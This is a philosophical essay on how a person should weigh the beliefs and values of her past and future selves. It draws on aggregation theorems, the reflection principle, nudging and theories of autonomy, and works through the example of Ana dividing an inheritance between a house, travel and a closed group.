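Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a condition that applies more widely. It requires unanimous preference and some belief that, if everyone held it, would justify the choice for each of them. The woman's gamble fails this test, because self 1 would need a credence in S above 2/3 and self 2 one below 1/3. Now suppose instead that both selves gain 5 if S happens and lose 10 if it doesn't, and that their credences are 0.9 and 0.7. Both want to accept, and any shared credence above 2/3 would justify accepting, so their agreement counts under the no-betting condition. It doesn't count under the lottery condition, because their credences differ.

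Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Mongin describes an urn with very few white balls, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Suppose one ball in a hundred is white, and both people draw a white one. Neither knows what the other drew. Each knows that the number of white balls drawn is even only if the other person also drew a white one, so each has a credence of 0.01 that it is even. But an observer who knew about both draws would be certain that the number is even.

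A bet that pays 99 if the number is even and loses 1 if it is odd has an expected value of 0 for both of them. Because they agree on the probability, the bet is a lottery, and the 2004 condition requires the group to be indifferent to it. But if the group combined their evidence, it would know that the bet wins. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this general objection to the condition. It adds that the possibilities people have ruled out reveal their private information, so a planner who knows their beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to combine their evidence. An earlier version, *Bayesian social aggregation, almost-objective*, treats what the group should believe as a question about evidence and how to weight its members as a question of ethics. On that approach, a Pareto condition should not determine the group's beliefs.

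This objection matters less for successive selves with good memories. If the same person draws both balls, she will remember the first when she draws the second. The objection matters more when a past self knew something the chooser has forgotten, or when the chooser still believes an old conclusion but no longer has the evidence for it.

Averaging credences also gives different results depending on whether we average before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose the two selves, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in S, learn something that is twice as likely if S is true as if it is false. If we average their credences first, we get 0.5, which the evidence raises to 0.67. If they update first, they move to about 0.95 and 0.18, which average 0.56. A group that averages credences therefore can't follow a single plan for learning from evidence.

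Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that the only way to avoid this while satisfying a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity condition is to take an ordinary average of the utilities and a geometric average of the credences. For two equally weighted selves and a yes-or-no question, the geometric method multiplies their odds and takes the square root. The odds on S are 9 to 1 for self 1 and 1 to 9 for self 2, so the combined odds are even. After the evidence arrives, the combined odds are 2 to 1, whether the selves update before or after we combine their credences.

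Geometric averages have a different drawback. They can change a probability that everyone agrees on. Pettigrew imagines two people who disagree about two badminton players' chances of winning a tournament. One person gives the players chances of 20% and 40%, and the other gives them 50% and 10%. Both therefore give the two players a combined chance of 60% and the rest of the field 40%. Geometric averaging reduces the players' combined chance to about 56%.

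Ana may not need to settle on one credence. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) lets several people jointly keep a set of credences, each a weighted average of their own. If Ana's credences that the group is honest range from her own 0.2 to the recruit's 1, the donation's total on her original table lies between 4 and 12. The house still wins under a simple sum because it scores 14. But under Nash bargaining, the group's share of the inheritance could be anything from nothing to 30%, so Ana would still have to settle on a credence.

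### Using the present self's credences

Pettigrew's rule, written out in full with weights αₛ,ᵢ that add up to 1 on each branch, gives an option this value:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × Σ αₛ,ᵢ × Uₛ,ᵢ(a), summed over every s and every self i who exists in s

Here each *s* describes both how the world turns out and which selves the chooser has in it. P is her present credence, and Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is self *i*'s utility for *a* in *s*. Using her present credence makes the present self a dictator about beliefs, but the rule still violates the Pareto condition. The woman still refuses the gamble that both her selves would accept. Pettigrew's rule is consistent with the impossibility theorems because he gives up the requirement to follow unanimous preferences.

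Pettigrew thinks the other selves can't call this unfair if the chooser has done her best to find the truth. But Ana at 45 will know things she doesn't know at 25, so it may seem unfair to judge the recruit's interests by what she believes at 25.

Pettigrew replies that a rational chooser's present credences already reflect what she knows about her other selves' opinions. Suppose her credence in S is now 0.5, and she expects good evidence to move it to either 0.9 or 0.1, which are equally likely. As with Effie's changing opinion of army life, the average of the possible later credences equals her present one.

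She may still have a reason to wait. Suppose an investment would give all her selves 6 if S is true and −4 if it is false. If she decides now, the investment's expected utility is 1. If she waits for the evidence, she will invest only if her credence in S rises to 0.9, which would raise the investment's expected utility to 5. There is an even chance of this, so the expected utility of waiting is 2.5. If a chooser can wait without losing anything but commits herself anyway, her later self does have a fair complaint. Ana can't wait, because the trust requires her to decide at 25.

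Ana also has to use the right present credence. In Pettigrew's formula, each possibility includes both the facts about the group and the self she becomes, so to evaluate the donation for the recruit, she needs her credence that the group is honest *if she becomes the recruit*. This may be higher than 0.2. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of joining if the group is honest, because she would see its good work, and a 10% chance if it is not. Her overall credence that she will join is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, as before. Her credence that the group is honest if she joins is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6.

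The recruit's rating for the donation is now 6, twice her rating for travel. Nash bargaining gives the group about 18% of the money, with 40% for the house and 42% for travel. Ana has not simply adopted the recruit's certainty, but she has treated the fact that she joined as evidence about what she would have found. If she thinks the group is equally good at recruiting people whether or not it is honest, joining tells her nothing. Her credence stays at 0.2, and the group gets no money. (Whether she should refuse to count a recruit with unreasonable beliefs is a separate question.)

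The defence is weaker when two selves have the same evidence but read it differently. At 25 Ana may be slow to believe in what she hasn't seen, while at 45 she may be quicker to trust, and perhaps neither attitude is a mistake. The later self can't say that Ana ignored evidence, but she can ask why only Ana's cautious reading should count. Ana can reply that she has to act on what she believes. But in the woman's gamble, Self 1 could likewise reply that she has to act on what she values, and Pettigrew does not accept that. Where no further evidence would settle the disagreement, an average of the two selves' credences seems fairer, perhaps with more weight for whichever way of judging has led to better predictions.

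## Excluding selves with unreasonable beliefs

Averaging two selves' credences is fair when both have judged the evidence competently, but the recruit may not have. She could be certain that the closed group is honest because she has kept its accounts for ten years, or because she hasn't heard a critic in all that time. Ana at 25 has to decide when a later self's belief should change her own, and what to do with the preferences of a self whose belief shouldn't.

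### When to defer to a later self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their later selves as experts. His *reflection principle* is:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

P_now and P_later are a person's credences now and at some later time. If Ana is sure that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident today. If she isn't sure what her later credence will be, her credence today should equal the average of the credences she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, as Effie's did.

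David Christensen gave the best-known counterexample, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. A man about to take it knows what he will soon believe, so the principle requires him to be 99% confident already, even though taking the drug is no evidence that he can fly.

Van Fraassen defended the principle by arguing that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Suppose the man's present credence that he can fly is 0.01. For one cent, he will sell a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly. Once the drug takes effect, he will buy the ticket back for 99 cents, so he loses 98 cents whether or not he can fly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) replies that a sure loss doesn't always reveal incoherent beliefs. It is incoherent to believe both a claim and its denial, but someone who suspects that she has such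 beliefs is only doubting herself, and she may be right. The man's present beliefs are coherent, and he loses money because, as he correctly expects, he will think badly later.

Forgetting causes a similar problem. In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner. She expects to forget the meal and to remember only that she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. Her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 0.1, but this gives her no reason to doubt that she is eating it now. In Frank Arntzenius's example, the memory survives. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If they go by sea, they will replace her memories with false ones of the mountains. Suppose they go by the mountains. She is certain of the route while she travels. After she arrives, she will remember it correctly but be only 50% confident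 that she took it, because she would have the same memories if she had come by sea.

As van Fraassen (1995) observed, most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Forgetting is easier to correct for than disorder. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, compares the later self to a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener shouldn't adopt her 5%, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should ask what she would think if she knew about the clouds:

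P_now(A | P_later = Q) = Q(A | X)

Here Q is a full set of credences that the later self might have, and X is what the person knows now but the later self will not. The woman eating spaghetti can trust her later self in this way, because that self would be sure about the spaghetti if reminded of the meal. If Ana has seen accounts that the recruit will have forgotten, she can ask what the recruit would believe if shown them again, so she doesn't have to exclude the recruit for a poor memory.

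Briggs keeps the reflection principle for a later self who has learned only truths, updated on them correctly, and lost no evidence. A self updates correctly if, after she learns E, her credence in A equals her earlier credence in A supposing E. If Ana is certain that a later self will meet these conditions, the principle follows from the laws of probability and a few idealising assumptions, such as that Ana knows her own credences. Learning that self's credence is then as good as learning what her evidence supports.

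The qualified principle can still be uncomfortable. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a breakthrough. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects her future evidence to be true and not misleading, she should share those doubts now, so she can't dismiss her later self simply for having lost faith in the discovery.

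According to *Deference, respect and intensionality*, whether a person must defer to someone at a given time can also depend on how she identifies that person and that time. Ana may have good reason to defer to "myself at 45" and much less reason to defer to "myself after twenty years in the closed group", even if both descriptions turn out to fit the same future self.

### Correcting for expected error

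People are rarely certain that their later selves will reason perfectly. They also shouldn't trust any adviser whatever she says. Elga would believe a forecaster who predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Briggs therefore adds a correction:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x − Dₓ

Dₓ is how far the person expects x to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. If she expects her later self to be too cautious, Dₓ is negative.

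Briggs illustrates this with Persi, a magician. A woman is 90% certain that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he has guessed wrongly. His report supports a credence of 0.95, so her later credence of 1 will be 0.05 too high.

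The correction for LSQ is usually much larger. Briggs considers a man who could become 99% confident that he can fly either by taking LSQ or by seeing evidence that justifies the belief. Without that evidence, his credence should be 0.001. Suppose he has an even chance of taking the drug and one chance in a thousand of seeing the evidence. Learning that he will be 99% confident should then raise his credence only to about 0.003. If he were as unlikely to take the drug as to see the evidence, it should rise to about 0.5. So how much a strange belief discredits a later self depends on how likely she was to acquire it from something like a drug rather than from good evidence.

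The recruit's credence that the group is honest is 1. Ana's own credence, supposing that she joins, was 0.6 or 0.2 depending on whether she thought honesty helped the group recruit her, so the correction is 0.4 or 0.8. The formula holds for any coherent credences, so she can't use it to work out which correction is right. But it helps by dividing a hard question into two easier ones, about what evidence the recruit would have and how much she would overrate it.

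Sometimes a later self's opinion justifies a bigger change than deference would. Pettigrew borrows a case in which ten people judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right, but nobody can predict who will be the odd one out. A woman in the group whose reasoning favours a claim is therefore 90% confident in it. If she asks one of the others at random and finds that he is also 90% confident, she can be certain, since she must be in the majority. If he is only 10% confident, she should drop to 50%. Pettigrew notes that the same would be true if the other nine were her future selves.

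### Four treatments

Suppose Ana decides that the recruit's certainty is unreasonable, and that her own credence of 0.2 should stand even if she joins. She could exclude the recruit, give her less weight, keep the recruit's values but replace her belief, or include her unchanged.

Replacing the belief follows the spirit of Harsanyi's distinction between a person's manifest preferences, which may rest on errors, and her "true" preferences, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Ana doesn't know all the facts, so she has to use her best credence instead. Pettigrew's rule already treats every self this way.

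Suppose Ana's credences in becoming the parent, the traveller and the recruit are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and she adds up their ratings weighted by these credences. Correcting the recruit's belief lowers the recruit's rating for the donation from 10 to 2. The recruit's ratings of 0 for the house and 3 for travel are unrelated to the group, so they stay the same.

| Treatment of the recruit | House | Travel | Donation | Choice |
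|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude her | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | House |
| Halve her weight | 4.6 | 4.45 | 2.1 | House |
| Keep her values, correct her belief | 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.2 | Travel |
| Keep her unchanged | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 | Travel |

Ana buys the house if she halves the recruit's weight, but chooses travel if she corrects the recruit's belief instead. The recruit prefers travel to the house by 3 points, and that preference involves no mistake about the group. Halving the recruit's weight still halves the influence of this preference, which is enough to change the result.

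Halving the recruit's weight also leaves half of her mistaken rating in place. This doesn't change which option has the highest sum, because the donation is far behind. But under Nash bargaining, with weights of 1 each for the parent and the traveller and a half for the recruit, the group would still get about 14% of the inheritance, whereas it would get nothing if the recruit's belief were corrected and all three had equal weights.

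Giving the recruit less weight is easier to defend when Ana can't tell which of the recruit's preferences depend on the mistake. If Ana averages credences as well as utilities, she can reduce the weight of the recruit's credences without reducing the weight of the recruit's values. Exclusion is more drastic, and suits a self too confused to have any stable values. Even the man on LSQ may have some. If he wants to jump off a roof because he thinks he would fly and enjoy it, Ana's method would keep his wish to enjoy himself but imply that he shouldn't jump.

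Ana has some reason to keep part of the recruit's actual preference. If Ana buys the house, the recruit will believe that people are going hungry because of it, and will be distressed even if the group is a fraud. Ana should include this distress in the recruit's utility for buying the house, but she can do so without also counting a loss to hungry people who would never have received the food.

### Deciding which beliefs are unreasonable

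The crudest test would reject any self who disagrees with the present one. Few people would defend this test, but it is easy to apply by accident. In examining the view that values are opinions about what is objectively valuable, Pettigrew suggests that Fernando may disregard his retired self. Fernando's opinion will drift away from charity without his learning anything, and Pettigrew takes the result to be irrational. Fernando's partner Franklin expects a similar drift, from preferring health charities to preferring educational ones. Because Franklin thinks both rankings are reasonable, he can't dismiss his later self. Yet the two men's opinions change in much the same way, and the clearest difference is that Fernando disapproves of the opinion he will end up with.

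An example of Elga's shows why disapproving of a future self's beliefs is not enough to exclude that self. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. If the first could now be 70% confident that she was right, she would have gained evidence that she is the better judge merely by disagreeing with her friend, which is absurd. In the same way, Ana can't conclude that the recruit is a poor judge just because the recruit thinks the group is honest. If she could, she would exclude every self who disagreed with her, and the remaining ones would support her opinion.

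We could have agreed before the forecaster predicted eggplants that almost no evidence would support such a forecast, so she isn't really an exception. It is far more likely that a charity is honest.

A test of coherence avoids the circularity, since Ana can apply it without having any opinion about the group. She only has to check that a self's credences obey the laws of probability and that the self updates them correctly. But this test excludes very little. Briggs points out that LSQ might work by giving people false beliefs that would justify their confidence about flying. They could then reason perfectly well from what they took to be evidence. A recruit who explains every missing sack of rice as a test of faith may be just as coherent.

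A better test is to examine how the later self formed her belief. Ana can ask whether the recruit would have heard from critics, whether she would have noticed if the leaders were stealing, and whether people who reached similar beliefs in the same way have usually been right. Ana can try to answer these questions without first deciding whether the group is honest. A recruit who carefully audits the accounts passes the test no matter what she finds.

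Ana still needs a standard for good ways of forming beliefs, and it will be her own. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of studying at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, who think, roughly, that people can choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that if she enrols, she will probably become 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks the university would ruin her judgement, she need not defer to the graduate she would become. If she thinks it would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, she should defer completely. If she expects some of each, she should defer partially. She can't learn from the laws of probability which description of the university is true.

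So the process test is partly circular too, though Ana can limit the damage. She can settle on a standard before she looks at what each self believes, and she can apply it to herself. If her credence of 0.2 comes from one hostile article, it may fail the same test as the recruit's certainty. She would then have no better belief to put in its place until she had looked for more evidence. (A self may also reason well about the facts and yet owe her values to manipulation, which is a separate ground for exclusion.)

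### When values depend on beliefs

We can correct a self's beliefs while keeping her values only if we can separate the two. They are easy to separate if the recruit wants hungry people to eat, because Ana can respect that wish while doubting that the group feeds anyone. But the recruit might instead want to obey a god whose instructions the leaders pass on, while Ana is certain that no such god exists. Once Ana corrects that belief, the recruit has no reason to favour the donation, so correcting her has the same effect on that question as excluding her.

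People's values sometimes change along with their beliefs. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. He now rates adopting her at 2 in either case, and not adopting her at 1. If he adopts her, then in five years he will be 75% confident that she has one of the two temperaments. By then he will also prefer that temperament, and will rate being her father at 6 if she has it and at −10 if she has the other. His overall rating of being her father will still be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × (−10) = 2.

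If he will have learned from good evidence, the reflection principle allows him to use the same 75% when he considers that later self, and adoption keeps its rating of 2. But if his later confidence would come from a horoscope, the better credence is 50%. Combined with the later father's values, this gives adoption a rating of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, which is below the rating of 1 for not adopting.

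But that may be the wrong correction. If the later father had never read the horoscope, he would not have come to value one temperament so much more than the other, and with his original values he would have rated adoption at 2. Replacing only his belief counts against adopting Sophie, but what he would have preferred if he had believed reasonably all along counts in favour.

Harsanyi's definition supports the second question, because it concerns the preferences a person would have with better beliefs. But the answer no longer describes the values the father will actually have. The more of a self's values a chooser replaces this way, the closer she comes to consulting an idealised self, and to facing the problems that Sobel, Rosati and Horne found in choosing one.

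### Knowledge that the present self cannot conceive

The reflection principle applies only to claims the present self can already consider. A student about to start physics knows she will one day have firm opinions about claims she can't yet describe. She can't assign credences to those claims now, or work out Dₓ for each.

She can still have reason to trust the physicist she will become. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses this in relation to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looks best by its starting beliefs, whatever it later learns. One argument for the theory is that agents always expect their own beliefs to guide them best. The essay argues that this is true only when the alternatives are beliefs the agent can write out in complete detail. She can expect her later beliefs to be more accurate than her present ones because she doesn't yet know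 what they will be. A mind may also be too small to represent every form that a later mind of equal or greater size might take.

Another advantage of testing how a self forms her beliefs is that Ana can do it without knowing what the beliefs are. If she might train as a doctor, she can already trust her older self about medicine. But members of the closed group may say that outsiders can't understand their teaching until they join. They could be right, and Ana's failure to understand it is no evidence against them.

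Ana can look for effects that an outsider could check. For example, members might predict events unusually well, or people who left the group might still think they had learned something there. A student can find many such signs before she enrols in physics. If Ana can find none for the group, she has little reason to raise her credence because of what the recruit would claim to know, but she can still give weight to what the recruit would value.

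## Excluding selves with corrupting histories

Suppose the recruit keeps the closed group's accounts, knows that it feeds the hungry, and reasons about the evidence as well as anyone. Ana at 25 then has no objection to the recruit's beliefs. But Ana has also heard that new members sleep four hours a night, hand over their phones, and have to apologise in public if they doubt the leaders. After six months, most want to serve the group above all else. Ana has to decide whether this history is a reason to keep the recruit out of the electorate.

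The recruit will see no such reason, because she is glad she joined. If a person's approval of her own values were enough to make their history acceptable, Ana would have to include the recruit.

### Approval after the fact

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a rule of this kind for *nudges* in 2008. Nudges are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. A cafeteria nudges its customers when it lists the healthy dishes first. Under the "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards if she had all the relevant evidence, had plenty of time and reasoned without error.

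L. A. Paul and Sunstein later found a problem with this test. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates the problem with a man who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting a child, and he comes to love the child. He is now glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, but he is glad only because it changed his values. Giving him more evidence or correcting his reasoning would make no difference, since he would still have the new values. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, call the test indeterminate for such choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

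Elizabeth Harman had already criticised "I'll be glad I did it" as a reason for acting. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and not wish for a different one. So if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, but that is plainly a bad reason not to wait.

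One repair is to require approval both before and after the choice. This blocks the nudge to adopt, since the man doesn't want a child now. But it fails for an eager adopter, who rates a life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120. If he adopts, he will rate his life as a parent at only 12 and the childless alternative at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, so the requirement permits adoption, even though he would give up a life he would rate at 120 for one he would rate at 12.

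Pettigrew keeps the idea of asking at both times but changes the preferences that count. A nudge is legitimate if the person's combined utilities favour it before and after, where these are weighted averages of the ratings that his selves give to each life. Suppose each man now gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his later self one quarter:

| | Childless life, now | Life as a parent, now | Life as a parent, after adopting | Combined: childless | Combined: parent |
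|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant adopter | 12 | 8 | 128 | 12 | 38 |
| Eager adopter | 120 | 128 | 12 | 120 | 99 |

A man's ratings don't change if he remains childless, so his combined utility for that life equals his present utility for it. The test now forbids nudging the eager adopter but allows nudging the reluctant one, because once the reluctant man has adopted, he will give most weight to the self he is then, and his combined utilities will favour parenthood even more.

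The second result is hard to accept when we consider how a government might bring it about. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. When the new parent learns of these methods, he is still happy that the government used them. With the reluctant adopter's figures, the replacement test allows this manipulation too. The test would not allow it if he gave his present self more than about 97% of the weight. He could also treat the manipulation as part of the outcome and rate that outcome lower, but with the original weights he would have to rate it below about −26.7 to change the result, when he rates ordinary parenthood at 8.

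Averaging therefore only reduces the original problem. The later self's enthusiasm counts for less, but if strong enough, it can still justify the process that produced it. To avoid this, Ana would need an *exclusion test*, a condition that a self must meet before her ratings enter the average.

### Four tests of a self's history

Philosophers have proposed conditions of this kind in theories of *autonomy*, which is roughly determining for oneself how to live and what to value. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes John Christman's 1991 conditions on how a desire developed. They require that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

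The recruit may well meet the first condition. If the leaders had explained that they kept her awake to weaken her doubts, she might have thanked them. But she would have been exhausted and out of touch with her friends, so her thanks would not meet the second condition. Ana would do better to ask what the recruit would think after several months away from the group, with enough sleep and her old friends to talk to. If she still welcomed how she had come to her values, she would have a much stronger claim to a vote.

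Christman's wording requires a person to be rational only while the desire is developing. Under this wording, a woman could form an attachment sensibly, lose the ability to reconsider it, and still count as autonomous. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality as well, and Mele called this a step in a promising direction.

Mele's own account, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), relies on whether a process bypassed the person's powers of judgement. Ann is a philosopher who has come to love hard work over many years. Her colleague Beth was more easygoing until their dean hired brainwashers, who gave her Ann's values overnight. The two women now have the same values and would give the same answers about them, but Mele thinks that only Ann holds hers autonomously. He disqualifies a value if four things are true of it:

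- The person acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to control her own mental life.
- She can't in practice give it up.
- She didn't arrange the bypassing herself.
- Nothing else she values, or used to value, would support it, apart from other values that she acquired in the same way.

Months without proper sleep could bypass the recruit's judgement in this sense, but a moving speech would not. Neither would a lie, since she would still be using her judgement, though on false information. Ana can deal with lies by correcting the recruit's beliefs. The fourth condition matters if Ana at 25 already longs for a close community. That wish supports the recruit's later devotion, so Mele's conditions no longer disqualify it. This seems too generous if the group looks for lonely people because they are easy to recruit.

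Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences *adaptive* when they change this way without the person intending it. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options return, as the fox's would if he could reach the grapes. Preferences based on experience usually don't.

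Suppose members of the closed group are forbidden to own property. The recruit's rating of 0 for the house may then be adaptive, but her 10 for the donation is a new desire, so this test gives no reason to discount it. Ana could correct only the rating for the house. If the recruit would rate the house at 5 once she was free to own one, Nash bargaining would put about 97% of the money into the house, 3% into travel and nothing into the group, even though she still rates the donation at 10. All three selves would now value the house to some extent, so there would be much less need to divide the money.

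Elster counts a preference as adaptive only if the change is unintended, so his test misses people who deliberately adapt to poor options. In Pettigrew's example, a woman in an oppressive society could campaign for reform or learn to approve of the oppression. If her future self drifts into approval because she sees no way out, that self's preference is adaptive. Once that self is excluded, submission has an average rating of 2 and reform has 4, so reform wins. But if she deliberately trains herself to approve, Elster would call this *character planning*, and her new preference would pass his test even though her options are just as poor.

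Ana also should not discount every desire that fits a person's circumstances. A violinist who loses her hearing may come to love gardening. Her new interest suits what she can still do, but it has added to what she wants.

The last of the four tests is whether an earlier self would have approved of the change. Pettigrew explains why it is hard to say when a person must endorse her values to count as autonomous. If she need only endorse them while she has them, a contented addict is autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If she must have endorsed them beforehand, the addict is not autonomous, but neither are many parents, who did not endorse a parent's values before they had a child.

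The earlier self's view is most persuasive in cases of temptation. Someone wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once she has logged on, and after logging off wishes she had spent only five. Some philosophers would disregard the middle preference because it doesn't come from her "true self". Even if they are wrong, her earlier and later selves agree. The recruit's change, however, may last for the rest of her life, so Ana at 25 can't count on any later self to agree with her. If most people who leave the group come to regret what they valued there, that would be some evidence that the recruit is more like the woman on social media than like the parent.

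Ana could also ask her earlier self to judge the process instead of the result. At 25 she may not want to love a child more than her friends, but she can still accept that looking after a child is a reasonable way to come to love one. She would not accept going without sleep as a reasonable way to come to agree with the leaders.

Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person. If the social media user installs an app that logs her off after five minutes, she reduces a later self's autonomy by taking away an option, but as a whole person she may be running her own life. The recruit may have as much autonomy as anyone if it belongs to selves, provided she approves of her values now, but if it belongs to whole persons, her break with everything she cared about before counts against her autonomy. Pettigrew does not offer to solve these problems.

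### A strict upbringing and a new child

The harder part of designing a test that excludes the recruit is making sure it doesn't also exclude people whose values nobody would dismiss. Suppose Ana's strict parents punished her for answering back, did not let her go to dances, and taught her to save money and keep promises. At 25 she is still careful with money and is glad of it.

Ana's thrift fails a literal reading of Christman's first condition, because she constantly resisted it as a child. But children also resist good habits such as brushing their teeth, so it makes more sense to ask what she would think now if she looked back at her childhood. Christman moved in this direction in a 2009 book, where he asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait, meaning that she could not fit it into an acceptable story of her life. Ana does not feel alienated from her thrift, though her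 upbringing also shaped her idea of an acceptable story.

A review of that book, *The Politics of Persons*, notes that Christman's view allows people to hold authoritarian values autonomously. It suggests that we may have to accept this if people are to have authority over their own life stories, and that such people should perhaps keep their voice in democratic deliberation. But the reviewer finds this hard to reconcile with Christman's requirement that people's values survive reflection. If we apply the same reasoning to selves, Ana should exclude a later self that values obedience only if she finds something wrong with how that self came to value it.

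Mele's conditions do better here because Ana can ask whether she could give up a value. She now goes to dances without feeling guilty, which is evidence that she can revise what her parents taught her. A sister who panics at the thought of missing church may be unable to revise her religious values, though she may be quite able to revise her values about money. Elster's test applies most naturally to things the parents prohibited. If Ana had stopped wanting to dance only because her parents never let her, and would soon want to again if she could, her indifference would be adaptive. Consulting her earlier selves wouldn't help, since a five-year-old has no settled view about thrift.

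Becoming a parent resembles joining the closed group in some ways. A new mother also loses sleep and sees little of her friends, and she doesn't come to love her baby by weighing arguments. But her love passes a fair version of Christman's test if she still welcomes it once the child sleeps through the night. If she chose to have a child and expected to bond with it, she arranged the change herself, so Mele's conditions don't disqualify it. If the pregnancy was unplanned, she didn't arrange the change, but she may always have valued family. Elster's test might still cast doubt on the parent's 0 for travel in Ana's table, if she has merely stopped wanting what she can no longer do.

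Another difference between the recruit and the parent is that somebody set out to change the recruit. Pettigrew relies on a similar point when he considers a government that nudges people who have not decided how much weight to give their later selves. He argues that if autonomy only requires people to endorse their values on reflection, the government has not violated the new parent's autonomy, because the parent does endorse them. He objects instead that a body with so much power over its citizens should not shape what they want, and compares such nudging to teaching party propaganda in schools.

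The closed group has more power over its members than most governments have over their citizens, and it gets their money if they come to value the group highly. A baby doesn't plan to change its parents' values. Strict parents have power over their daughter and do plan to shape her values, but they may be acting for her benefit, and she will eventually leave home. Ana's case for excluding the recruit is therefore strongest if the group deliberately instilled the preference that would now make it rich.

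Even then, the recruit might have come to the same values on her own. Pettigrew accepts that a government may nudge people towards aims they would have set for themselves if they had thought about it. He expects the evidence for what they would have chosen to be statistical, drawn from similar people who have thought about it. Ana could look for people like her who got to know the group while living at home and sleeping normally. If most of them became as devoted as the recruit, the pressure may have changed only how quickly she adopted the group's values. If hardly any did, the pressure probably changed what she wanted.

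### Who applies the test

Ana would be applying these tests at 25, using values that were also shaped by her history. Her parents may have taught her to fear closed groups, just as the group teaches its members to distrust outsiders. The recruit could reply that Ana wants a house because her parents punished her for spending money, and that Ana's vote is the suspect one.

Economists face a version of this problem when they divide a person into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and treat the planner as the authority. Mitrouchev and Buonomo report that Sunstein himself came to doubt this approach. The doer's choices might give a person some of the best experiences of her life, even if she would have chosen otherwise beforehand and regrets them later. He concluded that we have to use an external standard to judge what makes her life better. Other economists would count only her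 fully rational selves, but they then have to decide when in her life she is fully rational. Mitrouchev and Buonomo point out that one person may make the most sense of her life at 24 and another at 67.

Pettigrew leaves the decision to the chooser. She must give other selves fair weights, but she need not ask what weights they would have chosen in her place, just as someone who decides for a group need not ask what weights each member would have chosen. So Ana applies the test, and the recruit's opinion of Ana doesn't count. This prevents a regress, but it leaves Ana to judge a case in which she has a stake.

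As with beliefs, she can reduce the danger by choosing a neutral test and applying it to herself too. The test could cover loss of sleep, isolation, punishment for asking questions, secrecy about methods, and whether the people who shaped the self stood to gain. If her parents punished her whenever she asked about the neighbours' religion, her distrust of closed groups may fail the test. If it does, she should not use it to exclude the recruit, though she could still object to the sleepless nights.

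The two women may agree on every fact about those nights and still disagree about whether they matter. Pettigrew discusses a similar dispute, in which a government and a citizen have different ideas of what is rational. He would nearly always use the citizen's idea, unless she holds it only because she hasn't seen the arguments against it. But he also notes that the choice may change her idea of rationality. Deferring to her then doesn't settle the dispute, because it is between two of her own selves.

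### Excluding a self or lowering her weight

On Pettigrew's account, a chooser should normally give every self some weight, but she may give none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. If a woman now thinks eating meat is deeply wrong, for example, she may ignore a past self who valued it. She may also give a low weight to a self whose values seem alien to her, but she doesn't have to. Neither exception covers a self with decent values and a corrupt history. If Ana wants to exclude the recruit because of her history, she has to add her own exception.

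She may not need to go that far. Adding up the original ratings favours the house with or without the recruit. If Ana triples the recruit's ratings and gives her a weight of *w*, the totals are:

- House: 14
- Travel: 10 + 9*w*
- Donation: 2 + 30*w*

The house wins whenever *w* is below 0.4. Ana can therefore buy the house without deciding whether the recruit deserves 0.3, 0.1 or nothing.

Under Nash bargaining, the recruit's units don't matter, but her weight affects the split continuously. These are the results if the parent and the traveller keep a weight of 1 each and the disagreement point is 0 for everyone:

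| Recruit's weight | House | Travel | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
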